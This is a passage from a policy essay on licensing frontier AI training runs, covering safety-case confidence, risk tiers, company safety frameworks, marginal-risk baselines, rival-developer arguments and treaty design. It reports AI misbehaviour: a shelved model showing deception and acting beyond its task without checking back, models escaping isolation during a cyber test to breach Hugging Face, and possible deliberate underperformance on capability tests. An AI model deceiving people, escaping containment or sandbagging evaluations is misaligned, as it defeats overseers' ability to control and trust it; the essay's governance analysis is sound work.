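The error-cost rule needs a single probability, and reviewers would have to get it from a safety case that may contain dozens of claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, for an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. They use a weather forecaster to explain the difference between a risk and the confidence in it. If a forecaster has been right 19 times out of 20, listeners can be 95 percent confident in the next forecast, whatever it predicts. A developer can make a bold claim, such as "no cyber risk", but reviewers will have little confidence in it. They will have more confidence in a modest claim about the likely damage.

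Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Assessors check that the conclusion follows from the claims beneath it and weigh the evidence for each claim. They then search for "defeaters", or reasons part of the argument might be false. Finally, they give each surviving claim a probability and combine the results.

One part of the cyber argument is that the company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues gave its three supporting claims illustrative probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent. If the claims are independent and every step linking them to the conclusion is certain, confidence in the conclusion is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43 percent. Assessors who cannot assume independence can instead add up the doubts (40, 10 and 20 percent), which total 70 percent,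 so confidence is at least 30 percent.

This small part of the argument has seven components, counting the linking assumptions. With either method, 95 percent confidence in the whole requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each component. An argument with seventy components would require about 99.93 percent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such figures where a claim depends on a forecast. Several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent.

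Unknown attacks cause a deeper problem. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for one after release. Reviewers will have some doubt about the monitoring, but they can't tell how much that doubt matters because they can't estimate the damage an unknown attack could do if the monitoring missed it.

The component probabilities are also judgements. Barrett and colleagues got some of theirs by having language models act as an expert panel, which makes the procedure repeatable but doesn't make it accurate. They found it hard to quantify confidence but thought that trying improved the safety case.

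The search for defeaters may therefore be worth more than the final percentage. Barrett and colleagues want people inside and outside the company to attack the case. They give the example of outside reviewers who found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. But they leave open whether answering a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. An agency would need a view on this, because an applicant that has answered ten objections could look either thoroughly tested or badly prepared.

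### What "reasonable assurance" leaves open

Negotiators who can't agree on a percentage may agree on a verbal standard instead. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor, it must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate without endangering the public. In a 2009 decision on renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commissioners declined to equate the phrase with 95 percent confidence or any other figure, and instead based it on technical judgement and compliance with their regulations.

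Those regulations give the phrase most of its meaning. They cover pipes, pumps, operators and emergency plans in detail, and reflect decades of running reactors. A treaty that copied the phrase for AI would have no such rules behind it, so reviewers would have to decide how much doubt is reasonable. The hardest case would be an applicant that has done everything the science allows and still can't rule out a disaster. That applicant would pass if "reasonable" means the best that anyone can do, but fail if it means a fixed level of confidence.

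In 2024, California's frontier AI bill, SB 1047, at one stage required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Lawmakers changed this to "reasonable care" in August, and the governor vetoed the bill the next month. A standard of care concerns the developer's conduct, so a careful company can meet it while its model remains dangerous. That may be a fair test of liability after an accident, but it is a poor way to decide whether a dangerous training run may start.

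### Integrity levels in aviation and industry

Engineers in older industries require more work where failure would be worse, so they don't have to assign a number to every argument. DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, has five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could cause a crash to Level E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

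The tests also become more demanding. Level C tests must run every statement in the program. Level B tests must also produce every possible outcome of each decision, and Level A tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. People who did not write the software must check more of the work at the higher levels.

Makers of industrial safety equipment, such as emergency shutdown valves, use IEC 61508. In its 2010 edition, equipment that acts only occasionally must fail fewer than 1 in 10 times at safety integrity level 1 and fewer than 1 in 10,000 times at level 4. A colleague with no part in the project may assess the work at level 1, but level 4 requires a separate organisation. Carmakers use ISO 26262, which sets the level by how badly a fault could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether a driver could still control the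 car.

RTCA's drafters stated that reaching a software level does not imply a particular failure rate. Regulators accept Level A software because its developers did the prescribed work and because such software has a good record in service. An AI agency could likewise set the level by a system's worst plausible effect before anyone builds it. But aircraft engineers know what their software is for, and a program that controls the flaps will not turn out to have unrelated abilities, such as skill in chemistry. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent standard, so each developer decides how much safety work is enough.

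### Company tiers and the EU Code of Practice

AI companies have set their own tiers, based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control. A Tier 1 model gives someone trying to make a biological weapon little more help than a search engine would. A Tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

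OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. If it instead compared each new model with the latest public one, every model could appear to add little while the total risk kept rising. The loss-of-control tiers are mostly "exploratory", and for harmful manipulation OpenAI prefers to watch for abuse after release.

OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if the company can't rule out that it has, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the company's claim that the model is safe. But people at the company decide whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and no outsider could predict the result.

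The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to define risk tiers for the main risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must explain why a model within these tiers is acceptably safe, and add a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, it may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. Each company applies this rule to itself.

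CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose the level of risk they accept, but must choose it in advance so that they can't loosen it when a model is ready to launch. This protection is weak if companies can easily rewrite the tiers. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published the final framework without the thresholds.

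*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, the median was 18 and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

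Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Meta scored highest at 22 percent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria at all for misaligned models, explaining that its thresholds for them were only exploratory. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

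The scores measure what companies promise in one document, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, too late for the study. Even so, a vague framework gives an agency little to enforce. Stelling and colleagues also found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had allowed themselves to take rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic's text said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

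### An illustrative ladder for licensing

An agency could combine the error-cost rule with prescribed evidence. The table below gives an invented example. For each tier, governments have agreed how bad a false approval is compared with a false refusal, and this comparison sets the highest acceptable risk.

| Tier | What reviewers expect the model could do | *A* / *R* | Refuse above | Confidence needed | Evidence |
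|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add little to what public models offer | 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 95 percent | Forecasts from small trial runs, tests on the last model, a security audit |
| 2 | Help novices towards a weapon, or automate attacks on ordinary targets | 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 percent | The above, plus a full safety case, long studies with human novices, outside challengers and pauses for tests |
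| 3 | Carry out a new kind of attack alone, or evade monitoring | 99,999 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.95 percent | The above, plus separate arguments that share no tests, a second team that repeats the analysis and outside monitors who can stop the run |

The confidence figures assume that the applicant calculates a risk of half the limit, and that the real risk is 1 percent if its safety case is wrong. If *t* is the limit and *c* is the confidence that the safety case is right, the overall risk stays within the limit when *c*(*t*/2) + 0.01(1 − *c*) ≤ *t*. When the limit is ten times stricter, the permitted chance that the safety case is wrong is about ten times smaller.

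Nobody could honestly claim the confidence that Tier 3 requires. Even in an argument with only seven components, the doubt about each could be no more than about 1 in 14,000. Reviewers would rely mostly on the evidence column, as aircraft regulators rely on the objectives in DO-178C, but without the safety record that gives those regulators confidence in the objectives. Governments that adopted such a table should expect Tier 3 to operate as a ban for now. To allow some Tier 3 runs, they would have to openly accept a higher limit, or accept prescribed work in place of demonstrated confidence.

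### Where a ladder of tiers could fail

The agency would have to choose the tier before training, from a forecast. Even a developer with the finished model can find this hard. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have "Critical" cyber abilities. That is the top level in the company's Preparedness Framework, an older internal safety policy it keeps alongside the document for regulators. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first for any model. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

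Reviewers could adopt OpenAI's cautious approach and put a run in the highest tier that they can't rule out. Since forecasts are poor, this would put most frontier runs in Tier 3, so the tiers would do little to distinguish between them. Pauses for testing would help, because reviewers could assign a tier that holds only until the next pause. This assumes that dangerous abilities emerge slowly enough for tests to detect them in time.

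Records that companies already have reason to keep could improve forecasts. A template by the non-profit evaluator METR (2025), based on the EU Code, has a heading for estimates of when models will reach higher tiers. An agency could collect these estimates, compare them with the dates on which models reached each tier, and demand a wider safety margin from developers whose models got there sooner than they had estimated.

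A framework can also run out of tiers. OpenAI's description of Astra closely matches Tier 3 for cyberattacks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no Tier 4. Since the EU Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, OpenAI would need to add one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. A treaty that takes ten years to amend would go out of date much faster than a company policy, so members would have to let technical staff update the tests while governments kept control of the limits.

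Reviewers would lose some of their cheapest evidence as models improved. A low score on a hard benchmark can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own tests. Once every new model scores close to 100 percent, the benchmark can't rule anything out or distinguish a Tier 2 model from a Tier 3 one. Reviewers would then need slow and expensive studies of people using the model, just as the models became more dangerous.

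Developers would also have a strong reason to stay just below a boundary. Crossing one can be burdensome. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. The tiers work as intended if a company holds back a dangerous ability to stay in Tier 1, but not if it tests badly on purpose or repeats a noisy test until the model falls below the line. A model exactly at the boundary has about a 50 percent chance of scoring below it on one test. If the developer runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the model has an 87.5 percent chance of staying in the lower tier. The agency could require developers to register every test beforehand and report all the results, and could set the boundary lower to allow for error.

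A sharp boundary creates this temptation because the required evidence jumps there. Under the error-cost rule, the limit would tighten smoothly as the possible harm grew, so a model slightly below the line would face nearly the same demands as one slightly above it. Applicants would find that fairer but less predictable. Reviewers would also have to estimate *A* for each run, which would again allow the manipulation that fixed ratios were meant to prevent.

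### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model for falling short of the company's own standard. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back for instructions.

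GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was how it behaved, but the tiers for cyberattacks and weapons classify what a model can do. Astra could have stayed in the same cyber tier as its predecessor and still been less safe to release, because a capable model that deceives its users is more dangerous than an equally capable one that doesn't. An agency that looked only at capability would have missed this. Deception is also much harder to forecast than cyber skill, because developers can extrapolate benchmark scores from one model to the next but have no comparable trend for honesty.

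OpenAI found these problems after it had trained the model, so the case is evidence that testing before release can work, but only weak evidence about licences to train. The company also lost relatively little from the refusal, because it already had a strong model to sell and gave up only the improvement that the new one offered. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) records that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month. A start-up with one model and no other income would face a much larger *R* and might decide differently on the same evidence. A statement that a model missed the bar doesn't reveal where the bar was, so another company could not use the decision as a precedent.

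On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which comes closer to a licence to train. It calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, may continue. Full safety cases are still an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to an urgent safety alert.

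A rule that gives each reviewer a veto is itself a standard of proof. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each misjudges 20 percent of both safe and dangerous runs. If all three must approve, they have a 0.8 percent chance (0.2³) of approving a dangerous run but a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) of refusing a safe one. If two approvals are enough, both chances are about 10 percent. Reviewers who share an employer and a product deadline may need a veto before any of them will speak up. Among states, the same rule could stop nearly every run, because a government might use its veto to hold back a rival.

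## Counting the risks of not building a model or of a rival building it first

An applicant that expects a refusal will often reply that refusing is dangerous too. This reply usually merges two claims, that the world would lose the good the model could have done and that a less careful developer would build a similar model first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes both in the same sentence, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because AI has great benefits. He also thinks AI can be built safely, and most of his essay argues for slowing down.

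Lost benefits raise the loss from a false refusal, which is *R* in the error-cost rule, so a government that thinks no benefit could justify any chance of extinction can ignore them. But that government still has to consider whether a rival would build the model, because refusing a run lowers the chance of catastrophe only by *p* − *p*′, where *p* is the chance if the agency approves the run and *p*′ is the chance if it refuses. If *p*′ is as large as *p*, refusing doesn't reduce the risk, however severe the catastrophe would be.

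### The benefits that a refusal gives up

About 60 million people die every year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could prevent or delay. If a model led to treatments that prevented 1 percent of those deaths, a refusal that delayed the treatments by a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 800,000 expected deaths. The figures are close enough that an agency couldn't dismiss lost benefits as just a commercial complaint.

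*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. In its simplest example, AI raises income by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone, and society chooses how many years to use it before stopping. The choice depends on *v*, the value people place on a year of life divided by what they spend in a year, which Jones puts at about 6 for the United States today. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as *v* is below 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters at least as much.

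How long society should use AI depends on how fast extra spending loses its value. Under one standard assumption (logarithmic utility), society should use AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a 33 percent risk of extinction. Under another, in which extra spending loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57 percent and a risk of about 4 percent. Economists use both assumptions. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens lives, because the benefit, like the risk, would then be counted in lives.

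In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered that trade-off only for people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposed that AI far more capable than humans could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy young adult, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, building the AI lengthens the average life whenever (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or for any *p* up to about 97 percent. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had counted everyone who might ever live, and he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Reviewers can't learn from a training run whether to count future people, so governments would have to decide that beforehand.

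The 97 percent figure compares having advanced AI with never having it, whereas an agency that refuses a run usually only delays it. Suppose that a model would end all death on the day it arrived. Each month of delay would then mean 5 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 5 million in 8 billion, or 1 in 1,600. It is uncertain whether a month of safety work would lower the risk that much. For many of the cases he modelled, Bostrom himself advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability, because it depends on how developers build and test their models.

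Applicants would also have to separate the benefits of one training run from the benefits of AI in general. If three other companies have models that can find the same drugs, refusing the fourth a license would do patients little harm. An applicant that counts only the risk its model adds should therefore count only the benefit it adds, measured against the same baseline. Otherwise it could claim cures that a rival's model would have found anyway while leaving out dangers that the rival's model would also have created.

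Defence against cyberattacks is probably the most urgent benefit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI could help defenders repair software before attackers have equally capable tools. A refusal during that window could leave hospitals and power companies exposed. But OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its own models escaped their isolation controls during a cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agency could keep much of the defensive benefit by approving such a run on condition that only vetted defenders may use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That condition limits misuse by customers but doesn't protect against an escape during testing.

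### When a licence would make a rival less dangerous

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives one of the fullest arguments that pausing can be risky when rivals do not pause. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

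For a single application, the claim works only if the licence changes what the rival does. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe from the applicant's run and *b* the chance from the rival's. Let *q*₀ be the chance that the rival goes ahead after a refusal and *q*₁ the chance that it goes ahead after an approval. Ignoring the small chance that both runs end in catastrophe, approval lowers the total risk when

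*a* < *b*(*q*₀ − *q*₁).

If the applicant's run carries a 1 percent risk and the rival's carries 2 percent, approval lowers the total risk only if it cuts the chance that the rival goes ahead by more than 50 percentage points. If the rival would train its model either way, approval raises the total from 2 percent to about 3 percent. Rivals in a race seldom give up because somebody else is ahead, so few applicants could meet this condition.

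A better version of the claim would apply even if the rival kept building. A careful leader could use its model to repair the flaws that the rival's model would exploit, or spend its lead on safety work. The agency would be relying on the leader to do this, and could make it a condition of the licence. Amodei wants responsible companies in front so that they can pull others towards better practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

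### How the baseline changes marginal risk

Rivals also affect the calculation through marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually refer to marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, as long as it measures the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to models whose weights anyone can download. If a new model only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, releasing it adds very little risk, so blocking it would do little to protect anyone.

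The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. In an invented case, the limit on the added yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 50 in a million, and the total chance with the new model is 90 in a million.

| Baseline | Yearly chance without the new model | Added by the new model | Outcome |
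|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 10 in a million | 80 in a million | refuse |
| Best models of 2023 | 12 in a million | 78 in a million | refuse |
| Models that anyone can download today | 45 in a million | 45 in a million | approve |
| The applicant's last model | 60 in a million | 30 in a million | approve |
| The strongest rival model | 85 in a million | 5 in a million | approve |

A baseline that moves with the industry also lets total risk climb. If each generation may add 20 percent to the risk from the one before, ten generations multiply it by about six. Raman and colleagues warn of this kind of exponential growth, and think that developers of open-weight models in particular should not measure each release against their last. An absolute limit on the risk each generation adds slows the climb without stopping it, since ten generations that each add 40 in a million add 400 in a million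 in total. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Their rule holds total risk steady because a new railway has to match the old one, whereas an AI developer measures how much a new model may add to the risk.

One remedy is to freeze the baseline at a past date. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by what a team could do with the best AI models of 2023. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical attack rates to estimate the risk in a world without language models. But a frozen baseline counts dangers against a new applicant that nobody can now remove. An agency using such a baseline would refuse a modest model for allowing people to do what a stronger, freely downloadable model already allows.

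Two kinds of risk fit the method badly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no real baseline, because the danger doesn't exist without AI. The added risk of an open-weight model can grow after the decision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past its safeguards, which users can weaken with further training.

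### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some companies' safety policies take into account what rivals do. These policies are voluntary, but they indicate what applicants would ask a treaty to allow. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

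The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from the standards it recommends for the whole industry. The company wrote of the industry standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It made some promises that depend on competitors, mainly for models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. If a close competitor is careless, Anthropic makes no commitment to delay, but says it "would strongly consider pausing".

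OpenAI's clause has a narrower trigger because it responds only to a release that has already happened, while Anthropic's reasoning also covers what rivals are expected to do. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the April 2025 version. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026 but was already rewriting it, so the clause may change. Microsoft's framework is looser. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage under which the company considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight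 models.

If every developer had a clause like OpenAI's, one reckless release could lower the standard everywhere, because each developer would have to be more careful than the reckless one but not as careful as it had originally promised. Anthropic's promises could also raise the standard, because the company has to match its competitors when all of them are careful.

### Four applicants with the same excuse

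Suppose four developers apply to the agency for licenses in the same month. Each training run carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and each developer argues that if the agency refuses it, a rival will go ahead with a run that carries 2 percent. Reviewers who consider each application separately find that 1 percent is better than 2 percent, and they license all four. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or about 3.9 percent. The agency could have avoided the risk from these four runs by refusing all the applications and enforcing its decision.

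The four developers name one another as rivals. Each trusts its own safeguards most, so it estimates a 1 percent risk from its own run, while the other three estimate 2 percent for the same run. Each application therefore looks reasonable on its own. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that counting the expected risk from competitors could make every company behave recklessly, partly because each assumed the others would.

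Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A company can't avoid the risks of a rival's next model, but an agency that can also refuse the rival a license can. The only risks such an agency can't avoid come from models already in circulation and developers outside its reach.

A real rival outside the treaty weakens the case for refusing every applicant, but it can justify only one licence, not four. Suppose a developer outside the treaty plans a run with a 2 percent risk and will drop it if any member's developer is ahead. Licensing one run with a 1 percent risk lowers the total from 2 percent to 1 percent. Licensing two such runs brings the total to 1.99 percent, which is barely better than refusing both, and licensing three brings it to nearly 3 percent. The agency would therefore need a way to choose one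 applicant, presumably the one with the safest plan.

### Three places to put the argument about rivals

Negotiators could exclude rivals from the licensing test, have the agency set one baseline for every applicant, or move the argument about rivals to a political waiver. The table shows how each design would apply to the four developers if the agency's limit were below 1 percent, in which case every application would fail without that argument.

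| Design | Everyone is in the treaty | An outsider trains only if no member does | An outsider trains anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each applicant names its own rival | 3.9 percent | 3.9 percent | 5.9 percent |
| Rivals excluded | 0 | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| One agency baseline, updated after each licence | 0 | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Political waiver | 0 if governments grant none | 1 percent with one waiver, 2 percent with none | 3 percent with one waiver, 2 percent with none |

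Leaving rivals out of the risk assessment is the simplest rule, and it keeps reviewers on technical questions they can answer. But it gives the worst result when refusing a licence draws in an outsider that would otherwise have stayed out of the race. A government that foresaw this would leave the treaty rather than accept the refusal.

With a common baseline, the agency would publish one estimate of the risk that exists without any new licences, and applicants could not substitute their own. But the agency would have to update the estimate after every decision. If it kept the outsider's 2 percent in the baseline, all four applicants would pass by comparison, and the total would again be 3.9 percent. The agency would also have to predict what a secretive company or government will do next, which is a job for intelligence services, and members would accuse it of exaggerating or ignoring whichever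 rival they cared about.

A waiver would leave that prediction to governments. Reviewers would decide whether the run met the safety limit and publish their estimate. If it failed, the state sponsoring it could ask the other members to allow it anyway because of a rival outside the treaty, which it would have to name. Anthropic has a similar rule. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what competitors are doing. A treaty that required the same acknowledgement would at least prevent governments from presenting a run they had allowed out of fear of a rival as one that reviewers had found safe.

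Powerful states would probably get waivers more easily than weak ones, and if members always granted waivers, the waiver would in effect replace the licence. Members could allow only one waiver for each outsider and make it expire if that outsider stops. Combining a common baseline with waivers seems better than any single design. The agency can measure what released models already allow people to do, so the baseline should include that, while waivers should deal with what a rival will do next, which is a political prediction.

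### Leaving the treaty because of a non-signatory

A treaty also needs a rule for a state that decides a waiver isn't enough. Finke considers a cap on training computation that China and the members of NATO have signed but some less capable states have not. He recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases that figure on a scenario in which a non-signatory that was well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four, and Finke wants members to have time to stay ahead. The notice period would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that researchers had compared.

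Four months is enough only if members notice the construction on the first day. If they take two months to notice it, the outsider could start training two months before they are free to respond. The members would probably still have better algorithms, and the outsider's training run would take weeks or months. Reliable monitoring of chip sales would give earlier warning and make a longer notice period safe.

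Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no non-signatory had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, because withdrawals have caused trouble elsewhere. The United States still doesn't accept North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 is closer to the AI case, because President George W. Bush justified it by citing threats from countries and groups that had never signed. He said the treaty, an agreement with Moscow, hindered protection against "terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

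Member states could repeat the four developers' mistake if several cite the same outsider and all withdraw. Withdrawal also ends every obligation, including inspections, even though the member may want only one extra training run. Negotiators could therefore require a member to ask for a waiver before it gives notice of withdrawal.

### Whether states would hold back

Officials in the security tradition will object that no government would let foreign reviewers hold its companies back while a rival advances. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow frontier development and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies that coming second means losing.

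Martin and Kelly (2026) reply in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A game between two states, A and B, shows when that could be true. Suppose a state gains 4 points if it races while the other holds back, and loses 20 if it holds back while the other races. Each state that races also creates a risk of catastrophe that takes 8 points from each state. The table lists A's total first.

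| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −28, −4 |
| **A races** | −4, −28 | −16, −16 |

A does better by matching B, whether B races or holds back, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *g* be the gain from racing alone, *l* the loss from being left behind and *x* the expected harm from each state that races. When *x* lies between *g* and *l*, A should hold back if it puts the probability that B will hold back above (*l* − *x*)/(*l* − *g*), which here is 12/16, or 75 percent.

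*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Inspections therefore matter more than friendly relations when a state decides whether to hold back.

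The result also depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. If A counts the risk as a loss of 12 points instead of 8, it needs only 50 percent confidence in B. If A counts it as a loss of 3, it should race whatever B does, and no inspection would change its mind. The game-theoretic reply can persuade a government that already takes catastrophe seriously, but it gives other governments no reason to sign.

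Companies have sometimes held back without a treaty, despite competition. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest frontier run on hold and paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning after its models escaped, Constantin reports. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But Anthropic's pause covered release rather than training, and either company can reverse its decision on its own.

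Even two governments that wanted to stop racing could disagree about where to stop. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and an immediate freeze would make that lead permanent. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington will need to make threats to get a mutual deal. A licensing agency could instead set the same limit for everyone and let Chinese developers train up to it, but the United States would then have to give up its lead in exchange for the limit.

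## Shared evidence and separate decisions in the approval of medicines

States that can't agree on a limit might still agree on what evidence to collect and then decide separately. Medicines regulators have worked this way since the 1990s. A company that wants to sell a new drug in Europe, the United States and Japan can use largely the same trials and application for all three. Each regulator then decides for itself whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

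### The International Council for Harmonisation

Before 1990 a company often had to repeat trials because regulators in different countries wanted different data. The European Commission hoped to reduce this duplication, and American and Japanese regulators also saw the cost as a problem, according to EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, part of a training course for patients. The three sides founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) at a meeting in Brussels in April 1990. BfArM's *ICH*, from the German medicines regulator, lists the founders as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Commission, the Japanese health ministry and the drug industry's associations from the same three regions.

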